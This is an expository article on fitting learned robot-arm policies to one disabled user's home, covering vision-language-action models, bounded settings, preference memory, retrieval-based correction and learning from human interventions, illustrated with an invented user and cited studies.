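# Adapting and fine-tuning robot manipulation policies to an individual user's home after deployment

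## Why a robot arm needs fitting to one person's home

An assistive robot arm is a motorized arm, usually mounted on a wheelchair or table, that helps a disabled person eat, drink or fetch things. Older arms follow a joystick or a fixed script. Many newer ones run a policy, a learned program that turns what the robot senses, and often a spoken or typed instruction, into movements. The maker trains the version it ships with the arm, called the base policy, elsewhere with other people and furniture. Adaptation after deployment means changing the robot's behavior to suit one person's kitchen, body and habits.

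### How a policy learns and what it puts out

Most manipulation policies learn by imitation. A person drives the robot through a task by remote control while the robot records its camera images, its joint positions and the commands it receives. A recording of a task done correctly is called a demonstration. Training adjusts the policy's internal numbers, called weights, until the policy responds to a recorded image with roughly the movement the person made next. Fine-tuning is further training of an already trained policy on a small amount of new data.

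The large policies of this kind are vision-language-action models (VLAs), which take in camera images and a language instruction and output robot actions. *Splat2Act* (Ye, Jaganathan and colleagues, 2026) opens with the example of a user who wants a pill bottle from a shelf. The paper's robot sends the policy one picture each from its head and wrist cameras, its current joint positions, and the user's words. The policy returns an action chunk, a short run of commands for the arm and gripper. The robot carries out the chunk, takes new pictures and queries the policy again, repeating this until the gripper holds the bottle, without anyone entering the height of the shelf.

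Figure's *Helix*, a vision-language-action model for humanoid robots, has a slow part that handles goals and a fast part that sends movement commands 200 times a second. *Introducing Helix 02* describes a later version that also uses input from palm cameras and fingertip touch sensors.

The training rule matters for what follows. Ye and colleagues fine-tuned π0.5, a VLA from the company Physical Intelligence, with a method called flow matching. It takes a demonstrated chunk *a* and a chunk of pure random noise *ε*, and blends them:

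x_t = t·a + (1 − t)·ε, with t between 0 and 1.

The network receives the blend x_t, the value of t and the observation *o* (images, joint positions, instruction), and predicts the direction from the noise to the demonstration, a − ε. Training reduces the squared error ‖v(x_t, o, t) − (a − ε)‖². This loss has no term for the person now using the robot. In use, the policy starts from noise and follows its predicted directions until it produces a clean chunk. A policy that learns this well reproduces the distribution of demonstrators' actions in situations that looked alike. If seven in ten demonstrators brought the spoon from the right, and nothing in *o* explains why, about seven in ten chunks will do the same.

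### An invented household

The worked examples all use one invented household. Ruth uses a power wheelchair and has very little movement in her arms. She can turn her head partway to the left and less far to the right, speaks in short sentences, and can press one switch with the side of her head. A robot arm on her wheelchair feeds her and holds her cup. Her husband is out on weekdays, and a paid carer comes in the morning and the evening.

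The arm approaches Ruth's mouth about 60 times a day for meals, snacks and drinks. That is nearly 22,000 times a year, so even rare errors will affect her often.

### Where the delivered policy stops fitting

The home is the most obvious source of mismatch. Counters stand at different heights, the mugs are new to the robot, afternoon sun causes glare, and the camera may not sit where it sat during training. *HOMEWARD* (Lyu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested several VLAs in simulation, moving the external camera through 1,599 variants while keeping the weights, robot and tasks the same. One policy, OpenVLA-OFT, completed 62.5% of its attempts overall but only 22.0% under the largest shifts. The policies' first planned movements still pointed within 1 to 4 degrees of the right direction, but their length was wrong by 17 to 28%.

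Suppose the carer knocks the camera mount while helping Ruth into her chair. A planned reach of 10 centimeters is now about 2 or 3 centimeters too long or too short. The policy gets new images after each chunk of actions, so it may recover. That is probably good enough for a mug on a counter, but it may not be for a fork near Ruth's teeth.

A policy that handles the kitchen well can still fail because of the user's body. If the base policy learned feeding from volunteers who leaned forward to take the food, the arm stops the spoon a few centimeters short of Ruth's lips, and she cannot lean forward to reach it. Seating can cause a similar problem. If the arm is mounted on the base of the wheelchair and the seat tilts separately, a ten-degree tilt moves a head 75 centimeters from the pivot by about 13 centimeters.

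Spasms are harder to handle because a policy may output several steps at once, in a chunk. Several of the policies that Lyu and colleagues tested output eight steps at a time. At 20 steps a second, the control rate in *Splat2Act*, eight steps last 0.4 seconds. If a spasm throws Ruth's head sideways at the start of a chunk, the arm keeps moving toward where her mouth was for up to 0.4 seconds, unless a separate component stops it.

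The arm also has to suit the user's preferences, such as how fast the spoon moves, which side it comes from, and which food comes next. Suppose the spoon comes from Ruth's right, passes between her and her husband, and interrupts every conversation they try to have over dinner. The food reaches her mouth each time, so a log of successes and failures would show no problem, and only Ruth can report it. FEAST, a feeding system designed to be personalized at home, gives users control over these kinds of choices.

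### Unfamiliar homes in late 2026

*Where Autonomy Works* (Rivière and Denain, 2026), a February review of household robots for the research group Epoch AI, found that most demonstrations came from robots fine-tuned on particular tasks in particular settings. The exceptions were laundry folding and tidying, which robots did reasonably reliably in new homes. The review found almost no evidence that robots could transfer cooking, kitchen cleaning, plant watering or taking out the trash to a new home.

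Figure published a much larger test on September 17, 2026. The company's founder, Adcock (2026), wrote that it had rented 30 homes in the San Francisco Bay Area and that its robots were working there "without any new training". According to a Korean account of the company's report, *Helix 2.5, 처음 보는 30개 집에서 집안일을 수행한 휴머노이드 모델* (Park, 2026), Figure had fine-tuned a separate policy for each of three chores on data from other places. It collected no data in the 30 homes, kept the test toys, towels and bedding out of the chore data, and used one fixed version of each policy throughout. The robots were therefore doing chores they had trained on, in homes and with objects that were new to them.

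Figure also ran a comparison policy with the same design and chore data but without pretraining on Index, the company's large dataset of human behavior.

| Chore | What counted as success | Without Index | With Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Folding towels | All four towels folded and in the basket | 12 of 140 (9%) | 87 of 140 (62%) |
| Tidying toys | All 13 to 15 toys in the basket | 7 of 140 (5%) | 56 of 140 (40%) |
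| Making a bed | Pillows and quilt corners at the head of the bed, quilt flat | 16 of 140 (11%) | 94 of 140 (67%) |
| Total | | 35 of 420 (8%) | 237 of 420 (56%) |

Figure scored the attempts strictly, with no partial credit and time limits of one minute per toy and three per towel. If a person had to step in for safety, the attempt ended and counted as a failure. The 56% is therefore fairly reliable for what it covers, but a robot that puts away 14 of 15 toys is still useful even though it scores zero.

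For someone in Ruth's position, what the test leaves out matters more than its success rate. None of the chores involves touching a person. The success rate counts a safety stop the same as a towel left beside the basket, although these are very different events for an arm near a face. The 420 attempts were spread across 30 homes, an average of 14 per home, which is too few to show how a robot performs after a month in one place. Figure changed no weights for any of the homes, so the test cannot show how much fitting would have helped.

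*Figure AI 宣称找到了机器人版 scaling law，同行却说它其实根本不会泛化* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet GeekPark (极客公园), reports criticism from two competitors. Tony Zhao of Sunday Robotics pointed out that the robot fails nearly half the time, and argued that useful work takes reliability as well as generalization. Nikolai Ensslen, who is developing humanoid systems at another company, took the numbers as proof that imitation learning does not generalize. That seems too strong, since the same chore data produced 35 successes without Index and 237 with it. Zhao's point is harder to answer. Sunday's own system folded 778 of 785 garments (99.1%) in a separate test, though folding one garment is easier than handling four towels and a basket, and neither task involves feeding anyone. Even if Ruth's arm were that reliable, at 60 approaches a day it would still fail about once every two days.

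Results can also be far worse than Figure's. Physical Intelligence's *π0.5* (2025) presents the model of the same name as one for unfamiliar places, on the grounds that every home is different. Ye and colleagues tested the model without adaptation in two scanned university scenes, an office and a conference room, and its success rate at picking up objects was 0%. The scenes only partly explain this, since the policy also had to adapt to their robot, a Stretch 3. After fine-tuning on simulated copies of the scene and its objects, their best version reached 62.5%.

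Some San Francisco residents can already hire a humanoid robot to clean their homes. A person operates it from a central location with help from AI (ABC7 News, *You can hire these humanoid robots to clean your home*, 2026). Tau Robotics, which runs a service of this kind, had cleaned more than 50 apartments by early September (Min, *Would you let a humanoid robot clean your home*, 2026). Using a human operator is one way to handle unfamiliar homes, but it is expensive for an arm that someone needs at every meal.

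### What better general policies could remove

The mismatch with the home looks like the most temporary of the three. Counter heights and lighting vary from house to house, but the robot's camera captures both, and the right movement for a given mug on a given counter is much the same whoever lives there. More data from more homes should therefore help, and so far it has. Figure's previous model needed data from the site where it would work. 爱范儿's *Figure 让机器人第一次空手进陌生人家* (2026) reported that Helix 2.5 matched that model's single-site success rate across 30 unseen homes with half as much adaptation data. Figure also trained on one, two, four and eight portions of Index and found that the error in predicting the robot's next action fell with each doubling, according to 极客公园. Nobody yet knows how steadily chore completion will improve as that error falls.

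Some problems in a home may not require any training to fix. When the camera has moved, *HOMEWARD* leaves the policy unchanged and corrects the image. It estimates the camera's new position by comparing the live image with one reference image from the old position, then redraws the scene as the old camera would have shown it. In simulation, on one set of 408 camera variants, redrawing alone lowered success from 79.7% to 72.8% because the 3D software broke up the thin, moving arm in the image. Success rose to 91.4% when Lyu and colleagues drew the arm from the joint angles the robot already has and pasted it over the scene. The method needs a 3D model of the robot and a record of the original camera position, both of which a manufacturer should have.

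Commercial pressure pushes in the same direction. Rivière and Denain note that nobody wants to retrain a robot after buying new pans. If progress continues, fitting a robot to a kitchen may well require only a quick check on the day of delivery.

Preference is different because two users can want different actions when the observation *o* is the same. Suppose Ruth and another user sit in the same chair, in the same posture, and each asks for a bite. Ruth wants the spoon from the left and the other user wants it from the right. Under the training rule, the policy has the same spread of outputs for both, so one of them will often get the wrong side. Data from ten thousand more homes would improve the estimate of what people usually want, but would not show what Ruth wants. The system needs information about Ruth, whether as a setting, a stored note, a longer record of past meals or a change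 to the weights.

Even a very capable model would need information from Ruth, who has one switch and short sentences to communicate with. The model might get that information through questions or by observing a week of dinners, which would make the fitting easier and perhaps make changing its weights unnecessary.

The robot may need fitting to some facts about Ruth's body but not others. A camera can see a tilted seat or a turned head, and a policy with enough experience of people who cannot lean forward might cope with her posture on the first day. It's unclear where that experience would come from, since recordings of disabled people being fed are surely much rarer than recordings of people folding towels. A single image also doesn't show how far Ruth can turn before it hurts, how long she needs to swallow, or what her spasms look like just before they start. These facts change over months,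 so a policy that fits her well in spring can fit poorly by autumn.

### The order of the work

If the spoon arrives from the wrong side, someone first has to choose what to change. Changing a setting may be enough and is far easier to reverse than changing the model's weights. Ruth then presses her switch or says "left", and the system has to work out which part of the movement she meant. Someone updates the robot only after these steps. The new version needs testing away from Ruth's face, with the cup and the fork as well as the spoon, because a change to one movement can spoil another. An authorised person then approves it. After that, Ruth, her carer and the people who maintain the arm watch how it behaves over real meals, and restore the old version if it gets worse.

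## Personalizing through settings, memory and choice of skills

Suppose Ruth's arm already has a tested way of bringing the spoon from either side, and the maker ships it set to "right". If the spoon comes between her and her husband when they talk, someone can change the setting to "left" without retraining the arm, and change it back after dinner if she dislikes it. If the arm only ever learned to approach from the right, there is no such setting, and switching sides is a much bigger job.

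The table lists the options by how much of the arm's behavior each can change, from least to most. It makes sense to try them in that order, since smaller changes are also easier to test.

| Option | What changes | What it could do for Ruth |
|---|---|---|
| Bounded setting | One value, within a range the maker has fixed | Switch the spoon's side from right to left |
| Stored preference | A note about the user that the system looks up before acting | Use the left side only when her husband is at the table |
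| Choice of skill | Which tested routine runs | Place food inside her mouth instead of stopping in front of it |
| Retrieved experience | The policy's output, which past attempts now influence | Shift the approach toward a path that worked last week |
| Retraining | The policy's weights | Produce an approach the arm never had |

Settings, stored preferences and skill choice select from movements that the maker could have tested in advance, but retrieval can produce untested movements even though it doesn't change the policy's weights.

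### What people ask a feeding robot to change

*FEAST* (Jenamani, Silver and colleagues, 2025) gives the most detailed evidence on how much settings can personalize a robot. To find out what their feeding system would have to handle, the team consulted 21 people who need help with eating. Nineteen were recruits aged 20 to 62, with conditions such as cerebral palsy, muscular dystrophy and spinal cord injury. The other two were community researchers, one with multiple sclerosis and one with a spinal cord injury, who helped design the system and co-wrote the paper. In 90-minute video calls, the team showed clips of the robot feeding people, including one where it failed, and asked about each person's needs.

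The answers contained 46 types of request, and people often wanted opposite things. One participant wanted the arm to move as fast as possible until just before it reached their head, while another has a tracheostomy and must eat slowly. One wanted the robot to choose the next bite during social meals, while another felt that pressing a switch and then waiting took control away from them. No single default can suit all of them, but most of the requests call for a different speed, distance, signal or order rather than a new way of moving.

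### From a spoken request to a changed setting

FEAST builds each skill, such as picking up a bite, as a behavior tree: a program that divides the skill into named steps and fixes when each one runs. Some steps have parameters that the user may change. For picking up a bite, they include:

- speed: low, medium or high
- wait before continuing automatically: 5 to 100 seconds
- ask the user for confirmation: yes or no

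If Ruth says "too slow", speech recognition turns this into text. A language model (GPT-4o in the study) receives the text along with the behavior trees, a short description of the situation and the required answer format. It might return an edit that sets the speed to high for picking up a bite and for bringing it to her mouth.

An ordinary program then checks whether the edit follows the format and whether those steps and parameters exist. If either check fails, the program sends the error back to the language model for another try, up to three times in the experiments.

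An edit in the right form goes on to a safety check. A new value must lie within the parameter's allowed range. An added step must be a pause, a wait for a gesture, or a retraction of the arm, which is allowed only from positions the team has tested. FEAST then either changes the tree or reports a failure. Finally, a language model writes a short summary of the outcome for the user's screen.

In this design, the language model doesn't control the motors directly. If the model misunderstands Ruth, the robot may move at the wrong speed, but it won't make a movement that the model invented. The summary is a weaker protection, because the model that writes it can also make mistakes.

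### What settings could not cover

Jenamani and colleagues judged that FEAST could handle 36 of the 46 request types. They credited 17 to an earlier University of Washington robot and 15 to FLAIR, an earlier system that some of the same researchers built. The comparison favors FEAST, since its designers used the same list to decide what to build. The ten missing types are more informative than the score:

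- Three needed a physical ability that the robot lacked: warming food, picking up finger food, and wiping the mouth of someone who stays still.
- Three needed better sensing or input: noticing food on the user's face, following eye gaze, and telling three quick button presses from one long one.
- Three concerned setup and memory: learning preferences over time, recalling the settings saved for a particular scene, and letting users adjust the arm's fixed positions without an experimenter.
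- The last was movement that looks natural in company.

Perhaps four of these would require training a policy or a vision model: finger food, wiping, noticing food on the face, and natural movement. The others look like ordinary engineering. The Washington robot already let users adjust fixed positions and switch between saved scenes.

The robot in *Lessons Learned from Designing and Evaluating a Robot-assisted Feeding System*, by Nanavati, Gordon and colleagues, relies less on language and more on direct control. Users tap the food they want in a web app and can pause the arm, send it back or redirect it at any time. The team worked with one of the project's community researchers, who has quadriplegia, to list what tends to go wrong at meals, such as the user coughing or getting drawn into a conversation, food falling off the fork, or noise stopping the voice control from working. He pointed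 out that users could fix many of these problems themselves if the robot let them. Another community researcher with quadriplegia later used the robot at home for five days and fed himself ten meals, some while working, watching a film or eating with a caregiver.

### Six meals with FEAST

Jenamani and colleagues tested FEAST in the homes of their two community researchers, who each ate one meal with no distractions, one in front of the television and one with company. Both ate until they were full or had cleared the plate, and the arm completed 70 of 76 bite transfers. Only one of the experimenters' 18 interventions concerned personalization. Eight concerned the web interface and seven the hardware, including four for a damaged marker on the mug handle.

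That low number leaves out some problems, because the experimenters didn't count a misunderstood request as an intervention. At the first meal, the person with multiple sclerosis asked to end each sip by pressing a button, because the robot kept mistaking a lean toward the straw for a nod. The language model also applied the button to the fork and the wiper, and it took five requests and two questions to get the right arrangement. At another meal, a request reached the system as "Top show continue confirmation pages", apparently a garbled "Stop showing", and FEAST turned the pages on instead of off.

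Both mistakes were harmless, and the users could correct them. But both users had worked with the team for about two years. An occupational therapist who was new to FEAST also managed to personalize it, but didn't depend on it. For Ruth, making five requests to fix one button would be a lot of work in the middle of a meal.

### Remembering what the user prefers

The same user told the team that repeating every request in a new setting would be tiring, and suggested that the robot propose a starting configuration. To do that, the robot has to store what it learns about a person and apply it in new situations.

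*Coloring Between the Lines* (Silver, Jenamani and colleagues, 2025) builds personalization into the robot's planner. The planner chooses values such as the plate's position, the arm's pose, the dipping sauce and the signal that the user is ready. Each choice must pass a set of yes-or-no tests, called constraints. Some are fixed, such as whether the arm can reach a pose without hitting anything. Many plans usually pass all the fixed constraints, so the method adds learned ones to select plans that suit the user, for example a threshold between 0 and 1 for how much of the user's view the arm may block.

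At an ordinary meal, the planner looks for a plan that passes both the fixed and the personal constraints. While the robot is still learning, it instead looks for the plan *v* that maximizes

(1/n) · Σ H(Cᵢ(v)), subject to every fixed constraint being true,

where C₁ to Cₙ are the personal constraints and H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. H is 1 bit when the system gives even odds that the user will accept the plan, and only about 0.47 bits when it gives 90%. The robot therefore tries plans whose acceptance it can least predict, since the answers to those are the most informative. It might put the plate somewhere that may or may not block Ruth's view, ask her, and adjust the threshold.

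The choice of which constraints to fix is therefore very important. In one of the team's simulations, a robot handed books to a person in bed and learned the person's range of motion as a personal constraint. Handovers outside that range simply failed. If Ruth's robot arm learned her range in the same way, it would sometimes make her turn her head too far to the right before it found her limit. Her carer or therapist should set that limit as a fixed constraint before the first meal, but the arm can safely learn by trial which sauce she likes.

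In a web study, 60 participants went through descriptions of five meals and compared the method's choices with those of a version that didn't learn. They preferred the personalized choices at every meal after the first (p < 0.005). The participants didn't eat, so the study shows that the method learns stated preferences, but not that the meals would be comfortable. One participant then had the fifth meal with a real robot. Without further feedback, the robot moved the plate to keep the person's view clear, and it applied the same threshold when someone added a drink to the table.

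A simpler kind of memory is a list of written notes about each user. Liang, Kruk and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Learning Personalized Agents from Human Feedback*, using a method called PAHF. When a request is ambiguous, the system looks for a relevant note and asks the user if it finds none. If it then does the wrong thing, the user corrects it and the system rewrites the note. The team tested PAHF on simulated household tasks, such as fetching a drink, with language models playing 40 users, and changed the users' preferences halfway through. The table shows the share of tasks done correctly in tests without further feedback.

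| Version | Original preferences | After the change |
|---|---|---|
| No memory | 32.3% | 44.8% |
| Memory, asks before acting | 54.1% | 35.7% |
| Memory, learns from corrections afterward | 67.9% | 68.3% |
| Memory with both | 70.5% | 68.8% |

After users' preferences changed, the version that could only ask questions did worse than a version with no memory. It still had notes on what each user used to like, so it found no ambiguity and stopped asking.

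Liang and colleagues also derived a limit on the number of mistakes. With both kinds of feedback, expected mistakes over T requests grow no faster than

K + γT · m⁻ᵏ

where K is the number of times the user's preferences change, γ is the share of ambiguous requests, and the system asks k questions with m evenly balanced answers each. Suppose 6 of Ruth's 60 daily approaches are ambiguous. Two yes-or-no questions each time would leave at most 6 × ¼ = 1.5 mistakes a day, at the cost of 12 answers. A third question would halve the mistakes and cost her six more answers.

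The K in the formula stands for about one mistake each time a preference changes, provided the user then corrects it. That is acceptable for sauces but not for a food that Ruth can no longer swallow, so facts like that shouldn't be stored in a memory that learns from its errors.

### Frozen policies that use past attempts

A policy is frozen when its weights no longer change. Its behavior can still change if something else feeds it new information. Wu, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *Dejavu*, placed a small correction network beside a frozen VLA and gave it a bank of past attempts, stored step by step. At each moment the system finds a stored step with a similar instruction and camera image. The network then computes a correction Δa and adds it to the policy's own action a₀:

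a = a₀ + Δa

The network learns before deployment to choose corrections that make the next image resemble what came next in the stored attempt. In the home, only the bank of stored attempts grows. On four real tasks, including putting a bottle in a box and napkins in a drawer, average success rose from 25.8% to 70.2% with up to 1,000 stored steps per task. Copying the action from the most similar stored step lowered success to 18.2%, so the gain depends on the trained correction as well as the memory.

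Shi, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *VLRLA*, also left the policy's weights unchanged after deployment. An added module uses a running history of images, actions and rewards to alter the input to the part of the policy that generates actions. They trained the module in advance on records of robots improving, so that it could learn how to improve from experience. Average success across 12 simulated tasks rose from 50.9% to 63.4%. On six of those tasks that were not in the module's training, the gain was smaller, at 7.3 percentage points. When a real arm placed fruit in a bowl or on a plate, the base policy succeeded in 21 of 45 runs. The adapted version succeeded in 19 on its first attempt, when it had no history, and in 28 by its fourth.

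One of their tests closely resembles the problem of Ruth's spoon. A robot was told to put a power adapter "into the plate", but there was a green plate and a yellow one. The camera image and the instruction were the same whichever plate was right. The robot could learn which one was right only from a reward of 1 or 0 after each attempt, and it succeeded more often once it had that feedback. A single press of Ruth's switch could in principle carry the same information. However, the policy had already trained on both plates, so it was choosing between two movements it knew.

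### How far bounded changes are safe

Limits on each setting help only if they are well chosen. At the first FEAST meal, the user with multiple sclerosis asked for everything to come as close to their mouth as possible. The system's limit of 7 centimeters was still too far, so the experimenters lowered it to 6. That may have been right for this person, who could lean forward and had experts in the room. But if a spasm moved Ruth's head forward at 30 centimeters a second, a 6-centimeter gap would close in 0.2 seconds, half the length of the 0.4-second action chunk described earlier. Limits can also be needlessly tight. During a social meal, the same user set the automatic wait to its maximum of 100 seconds and found it much too short.

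Settings that are safe individually can also be unsafe together. By the second meal, Ruth had asked for high speed, fewer confirmation screens, the closest distance, silence and a five-second wait, and FEAST had applied most of these requests. All 11 bite transfers at that meal succeeded. The arm still waited for an open mouth before each approach, but FEAST allows users to remove that signal. Without it, an arm with those settings would approach Ruth's face quickly and silently, whether or not she was ready. FEAST's safety check would accept each of these changes because it compares each value with its own range.

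A maker can't test every combination of settings, since ten settings with three values each give 59,049 combinations. But it could test every pair of values, because there are only 405. A few firm rules could deal with the worst combinations of three or more values, for example that high speed always requires a signal from the user.

Range checks also don't catch a custom gesture detector that mistakes talking for a request for food. FEAST users can record a few examples of a new head or mouth movement, and a language model then writes code to detect it. The detectors for the two gestures that one user made at home were 83% accurate.

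Retrieved experience is even harder to keep within bounds. In the home, Wu and colleagues' system stores only attempts that reach the goal, and favors shorter ones. Suppose a quick bite makes Ruth flinch but the food goes in. The system would store it as a success, and its speed would make it more likely to influence later bites. The method limits the size of each correction, but the limit applies to the model's internal numbers, so nobody can tell from it how many centimeters the fork might move. Shi and colleagues likewise measured only task success. Testing a frozen policy once doesn't cover what it will do after its memory has grown.

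Systems of this kind need a separate safety filter that works in physical units and applies regardless of where a movement came from. Nanavati and colleagues gave the Washington robot something close to this by setting it to stop if it measures more than 1 newton of force (roughly the weight of a small apple) while approaching the face. Such a filter still needs the right limits. Silver and colleagues likewise say their planner's safety depends on how well its developers wrote the fixed constraints.

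### When settings run out

If some combination of tested settings and skills already does what Ruth wants, someone should save it with a note on when to use it. If the only obstacle is a setting's allowed range, a qualified person should test a wider range, because retraining the policy wouldn't make the extra centimeter safer. Retrieval may correct a small remaining difference between what the robot does and what Ruth wants, but it needs the same testing as a retrained policy.

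Retraining becomes reasonable when the best tested combination still fails over several meals, or when Ruth has to keep changing the same setting within one meal. In FEAST, one user wanted more ranch dressing on potato wedges than on chicken, but the robot had a single setting for dipping depth. A separate setting for each food would solve that. Scooping also needed frequent readjustment, because the same scoop picks up less as the food's consistency changes. No stored value can account for that change, so the robot has to learn to adjust the scoop from what it senses at the time.

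## Turning corrections into training data

Suppose Ruth presses her switch because the spoon keeps arriving half empty. The robot records the time, some camera images and its own movements. This data doesn't show what movement the robot should have made, or whether Ruth objected to the scoop, the speed or the yogurt. Learning methods fill these gaps with assumptions about the person.

A correction is any signal from a person that the robot should have behaved differently. An intervention is a correction in which the person stops the robot or takes control while it is acting.

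| What the person does | What the robot records | What the method infers | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes over with a controller | Images and the person's movements | The right action in each situation | The person drives the robot well |
| Pushes the arm | The force, and when it came | Which qualities of a movement matter to the person | The push improves the movement |
| Says "left" | The words | The set of movements that fit the words | The person and the robot mean the same thing by them |
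| Picks the better of two attempts | The choice | What made one attempt better | The person usually picks the one they prefer |
| Presses a stop switch | The time | Stopping was better than carrying on | The person would have let a good movement continue |

### Takeovers

A policy trained only on good demonstrations has few examples of its own mistakes to learn from. One small error puts the arm somewhere the demonstrators never went, and more errors follow. DAgger, an early remedy, lets the policy act and has an expert supply the right action for the situations it reaches. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of the field, notes that this takes a lot of expert effort.

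*HG-DAgger* (2018) introduced a human-gated version, in which a person watches the robot, takes control when they judge that it is going wrong, and hands control back afterward. The policy then trains on the person's actions as it would on a demonstration. In robot-gated versions, the robot asks for help, often when its uncertainty about what to do is high. *Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism* (2025) cautions that the robot may not ask at the moments when a person would have stepped in.

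A policy trained on takeovers as if they were demonstrations also copies their clumsy parts. To measure how much this matters, Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues (2026), in *Q-OIL*, had eight people supervise a simulated robot on three tasks and scored each action against a strong reference policy for the task. People's takeovers scored worse than ordinary human demonstrations. The finished policies also often favored a different solution from the person's, for example grasping an object from the left where the person had grasped it from the right. A policy that copies such takeovers can learn two conflicting ways of doing the task.

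In the same data, people took over after the robot's progress had stalled or reversed for a while. The quality of its latest action barely distinguished these moments from others. Teegavarapu and colleagues built a simulated supervisor that follows this rule, and tests with it ranked six learning methods in the same order as tests with real people. The rule probably predicts takeovers better when a scoop fails than when the user dislikes how the spoon approaches, because a spoon coming from the wrong side still makes steady progress.

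### The noisily rational person

Pushes, words and button presses don't show the robot a complete movement to copy. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, treat all of them as choices. The person had several options, took one, and was more likely to take an option that leads to a movement they like:

P(c | r) = exp(β · r(ξ_c)) / Σ exp(β · r(ξ_c′))

Here c is what the person did, and the sum runs over every option c′ they had. ξ_c is the robot movement that c stands for, and r is the reward, a number for how much this person likes a movement. The constant β describes how reliably they choose the best option. At β = 0 they choose at random, and when β is large they almost always choose it. This model is called noisily rational or Boltzmann-rational.

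The robot uses the formula in reverse to infer r from what Ruth did. It starts with a probability for each possible r, multiplies each probability by the chance that a person with that r would have acted as Ruth did, and rescales the results to add up to 1.

Suppose the robot assigns a 50% probability to each of two hypotheses, "Ruth likes slow bites" and "Ruth likes fast bites". A bite at the speed she likes is worth 1 and the other is worth 0. She tries one of each and picks the slow one. The probability that she likes slow bites rises to 88% with β = 2, but only to 62% with β = 0.5, because a person who chooses that erratically might well have picked the slow bite by accident.

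To use the model for other signals, a designer has to decide what options the person had and which movement each one stands for. The word "left" can stand for every approach from the left, all equally likely. Pressing stop stands for the movement so far followed by staying still, and not pressing stands for the movement the robot had planned. Jeon and colleagues warn that the robot can be wrong about what options the person had. If it thinks Ruth could also have said "slower", it will take "left" as a sign that she cares more about which side it approaches from than how fast it moves, when she may not have known that "slower" would work.

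Designers also have to choose β or estimate it from the person's behavior. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) tested estimation on simulated people who gave too little weight to later events. Estimating β substantially improved what the robot learned from their comparisons, as long as the bias wasn't too strong. The improvement was slight and not significant for emergency stops, which are the easiest signal for Ruth to give.

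Comparisons are slow for a feeding robot, since each one takes two bites and gives at most one bit of information. Bıyık describes two faster approaches in *Training Robots with Natural and Lightweight Human Feedback*. In the first, the robot asks the question whose answer should reduce its uncertainty most, which made learning about ten times more data-efficient than earlier methods. In the second, it learns from spoken corrections. This took almost half the time of learning from comparisons, because people had to watch only one attempt and could choose which part of it to talk about. The robot still has to know whether Ruth means her left or its left when she corrects it.

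### What one push changes

*Physical Interaction as Communication* (Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2021) describes how a robot can learn from a push before it finishes the movement. Many robot arms give way when pushed and then spring back to the old path, so the person has to push again. The robot in this paper instead treats the push as evidence about what the person wants.

The robot scores each path on a few features, such as how close the cup stays to the table, and gives each feature a weight. The list of weights is θ, and the robot follows the path with the highest weighted total. When someone pushes, it first works out the path they seem to want:

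ξ_h = ξ_r + μA⁻¹U

ξ_r is the path the robot had planned, U is the push, and μ sets how far a push of a given strength bends the path. The matrix A spreads the bend smoothly along the path while keeping both ends in place. The robot then compares the features of the two paths, Φ(ξ_h) and Φ(ξ_r), and updates its weights:

θ_new = θ_old + η · (Φ(ξ_h) − Φ(ξ_r))

where η is the size of the learning step. The rule follows from the noisily rational model, with approximations that make it fast enough to run during the movement.

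Ruth can't push the arm, but her carer can. Suppose the arm carries her cup too high above the tray. The planned path scores 0.3 for closeness to the tray and 0.4 for closeness to Ruth, and both weights start at 0. The carer pushes the cup down and accidentally drags it a little toward Ruth, so the corrected path scores 0.5 and 0.45. With η = 1, the weights become 0.2 and 0.05. The robot plans again and carries the cup lower, as the carer wanted, but it has also learned from the accidental drag to come closer to Ruth.

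To limit this, Losey and colleagues tried updating only the feature that changed most. In the example, the tray weight would become 0.2 and the other weight would stay at 0. They tested the idea on a simulated person who wanted a cup carried closer to the table, but whose noisy pushes tended to move it toward their own body. When the robot updated every feature, this person corrected it during an average of 5.24 timesteps. Updating one feature at a time cut that by about a third, to 3.56. With a simulated person who pushed accurately, both versions did equally well.

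The results with real people were more mixed. Twelve people corrected a Kinova JACO2 arm carrying a cup. When both the height and the tilt of the cup were wrong, updating one feature at a time gave the robot a more accurate estimate of what they wanted. When only the height was wrong, it kept the tilt more accurate but learned the height less well. This method didn't significantly reduce how long or how hard people pushed, so the reduction in effort seen in simulation hasn't yet appeared with real users. In a separate study with ten people, learning from pushes reduced both time and force compared with an arm that springs back (p < 0.0001).

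Learning from corrections depends on the robot having the right features. If Ruth's husband pushes the arm away because it blocks her view of him, and the robot has no feature for her view, it will attribute the push to the arm's height or distance instead.

### Which earlier action caused the correction?

Suppose the arm tilts the spoon slightly while lifting it, soup starts to drip four seconds later, and Ruth presses her switch. The last movement before the press was harmless. Working out which action caused the problem is called credit assignment.

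Expert Intervention Learning (EIL), an earlier method by Spencer and colleagues, labels a short stretch just before the intervention as bad. *Improving Driver Satisfaction with a Driving Function Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (2026) explains that EIL counts stretches without intervention as good enough because the person accepted them. If the person reacts late, the mistake can fall outside the stretch labeled as bad and be counted as good.

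Zhu, Meger and Dudek (2026), in *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions*, published a method for late reactions in October, called Learning from Delayed Interventions (LfDI). They model the person as keeping a rough running total of the robot's errors over the last w steps and stepping in when it passes a threshold α:

c*(s_{t−w}, a_{t−w}) + … + c*(s_t, a_t) > α

Here c* is the cost, in the person's judgment, of taking action a in situation s. An attentive person has a low α and steps in early, while a distracted one has a high α. The robot has no access to the costs or α, so the person labels how late each intervention was. Label 1 means the mistake was minor, 2 means it would cause a crash within ten steps, 3 means the situation needed immediate action, and 4 means it was already too late. The person can add the labels afterward.

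The method then compares pairs of segments, each w steps long. If one segment ended in an intervention and another didn't, and the first has the same or a higher α, the first must have cost more. Its total went over its threshold, and the other's total stayed under a threshold that was no higher. A neural network learns a cost c for every action so that the totals C₁ and C₂ of the two segments fit these comparisons:

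P(segment 1 cost more) = exp(C₁) / (exp(C₁) + exp(C₂))

Identifying the action that prompted a press requires many comparisons. If lifting the spoon appears in segments with and without a press, but tilting it appears mostly in segments with one, assigning most of the cost to the tilt fits the comparisons best.

The comparisons alone don't determine the costs precisely enough, so the team also added random errors to the expert's actions and trained the network to give each altered action a cost equal to the size of its error. They then retrained the policy to imitate the expert where the expert had acted and to avoid high-cost actions everywhere.

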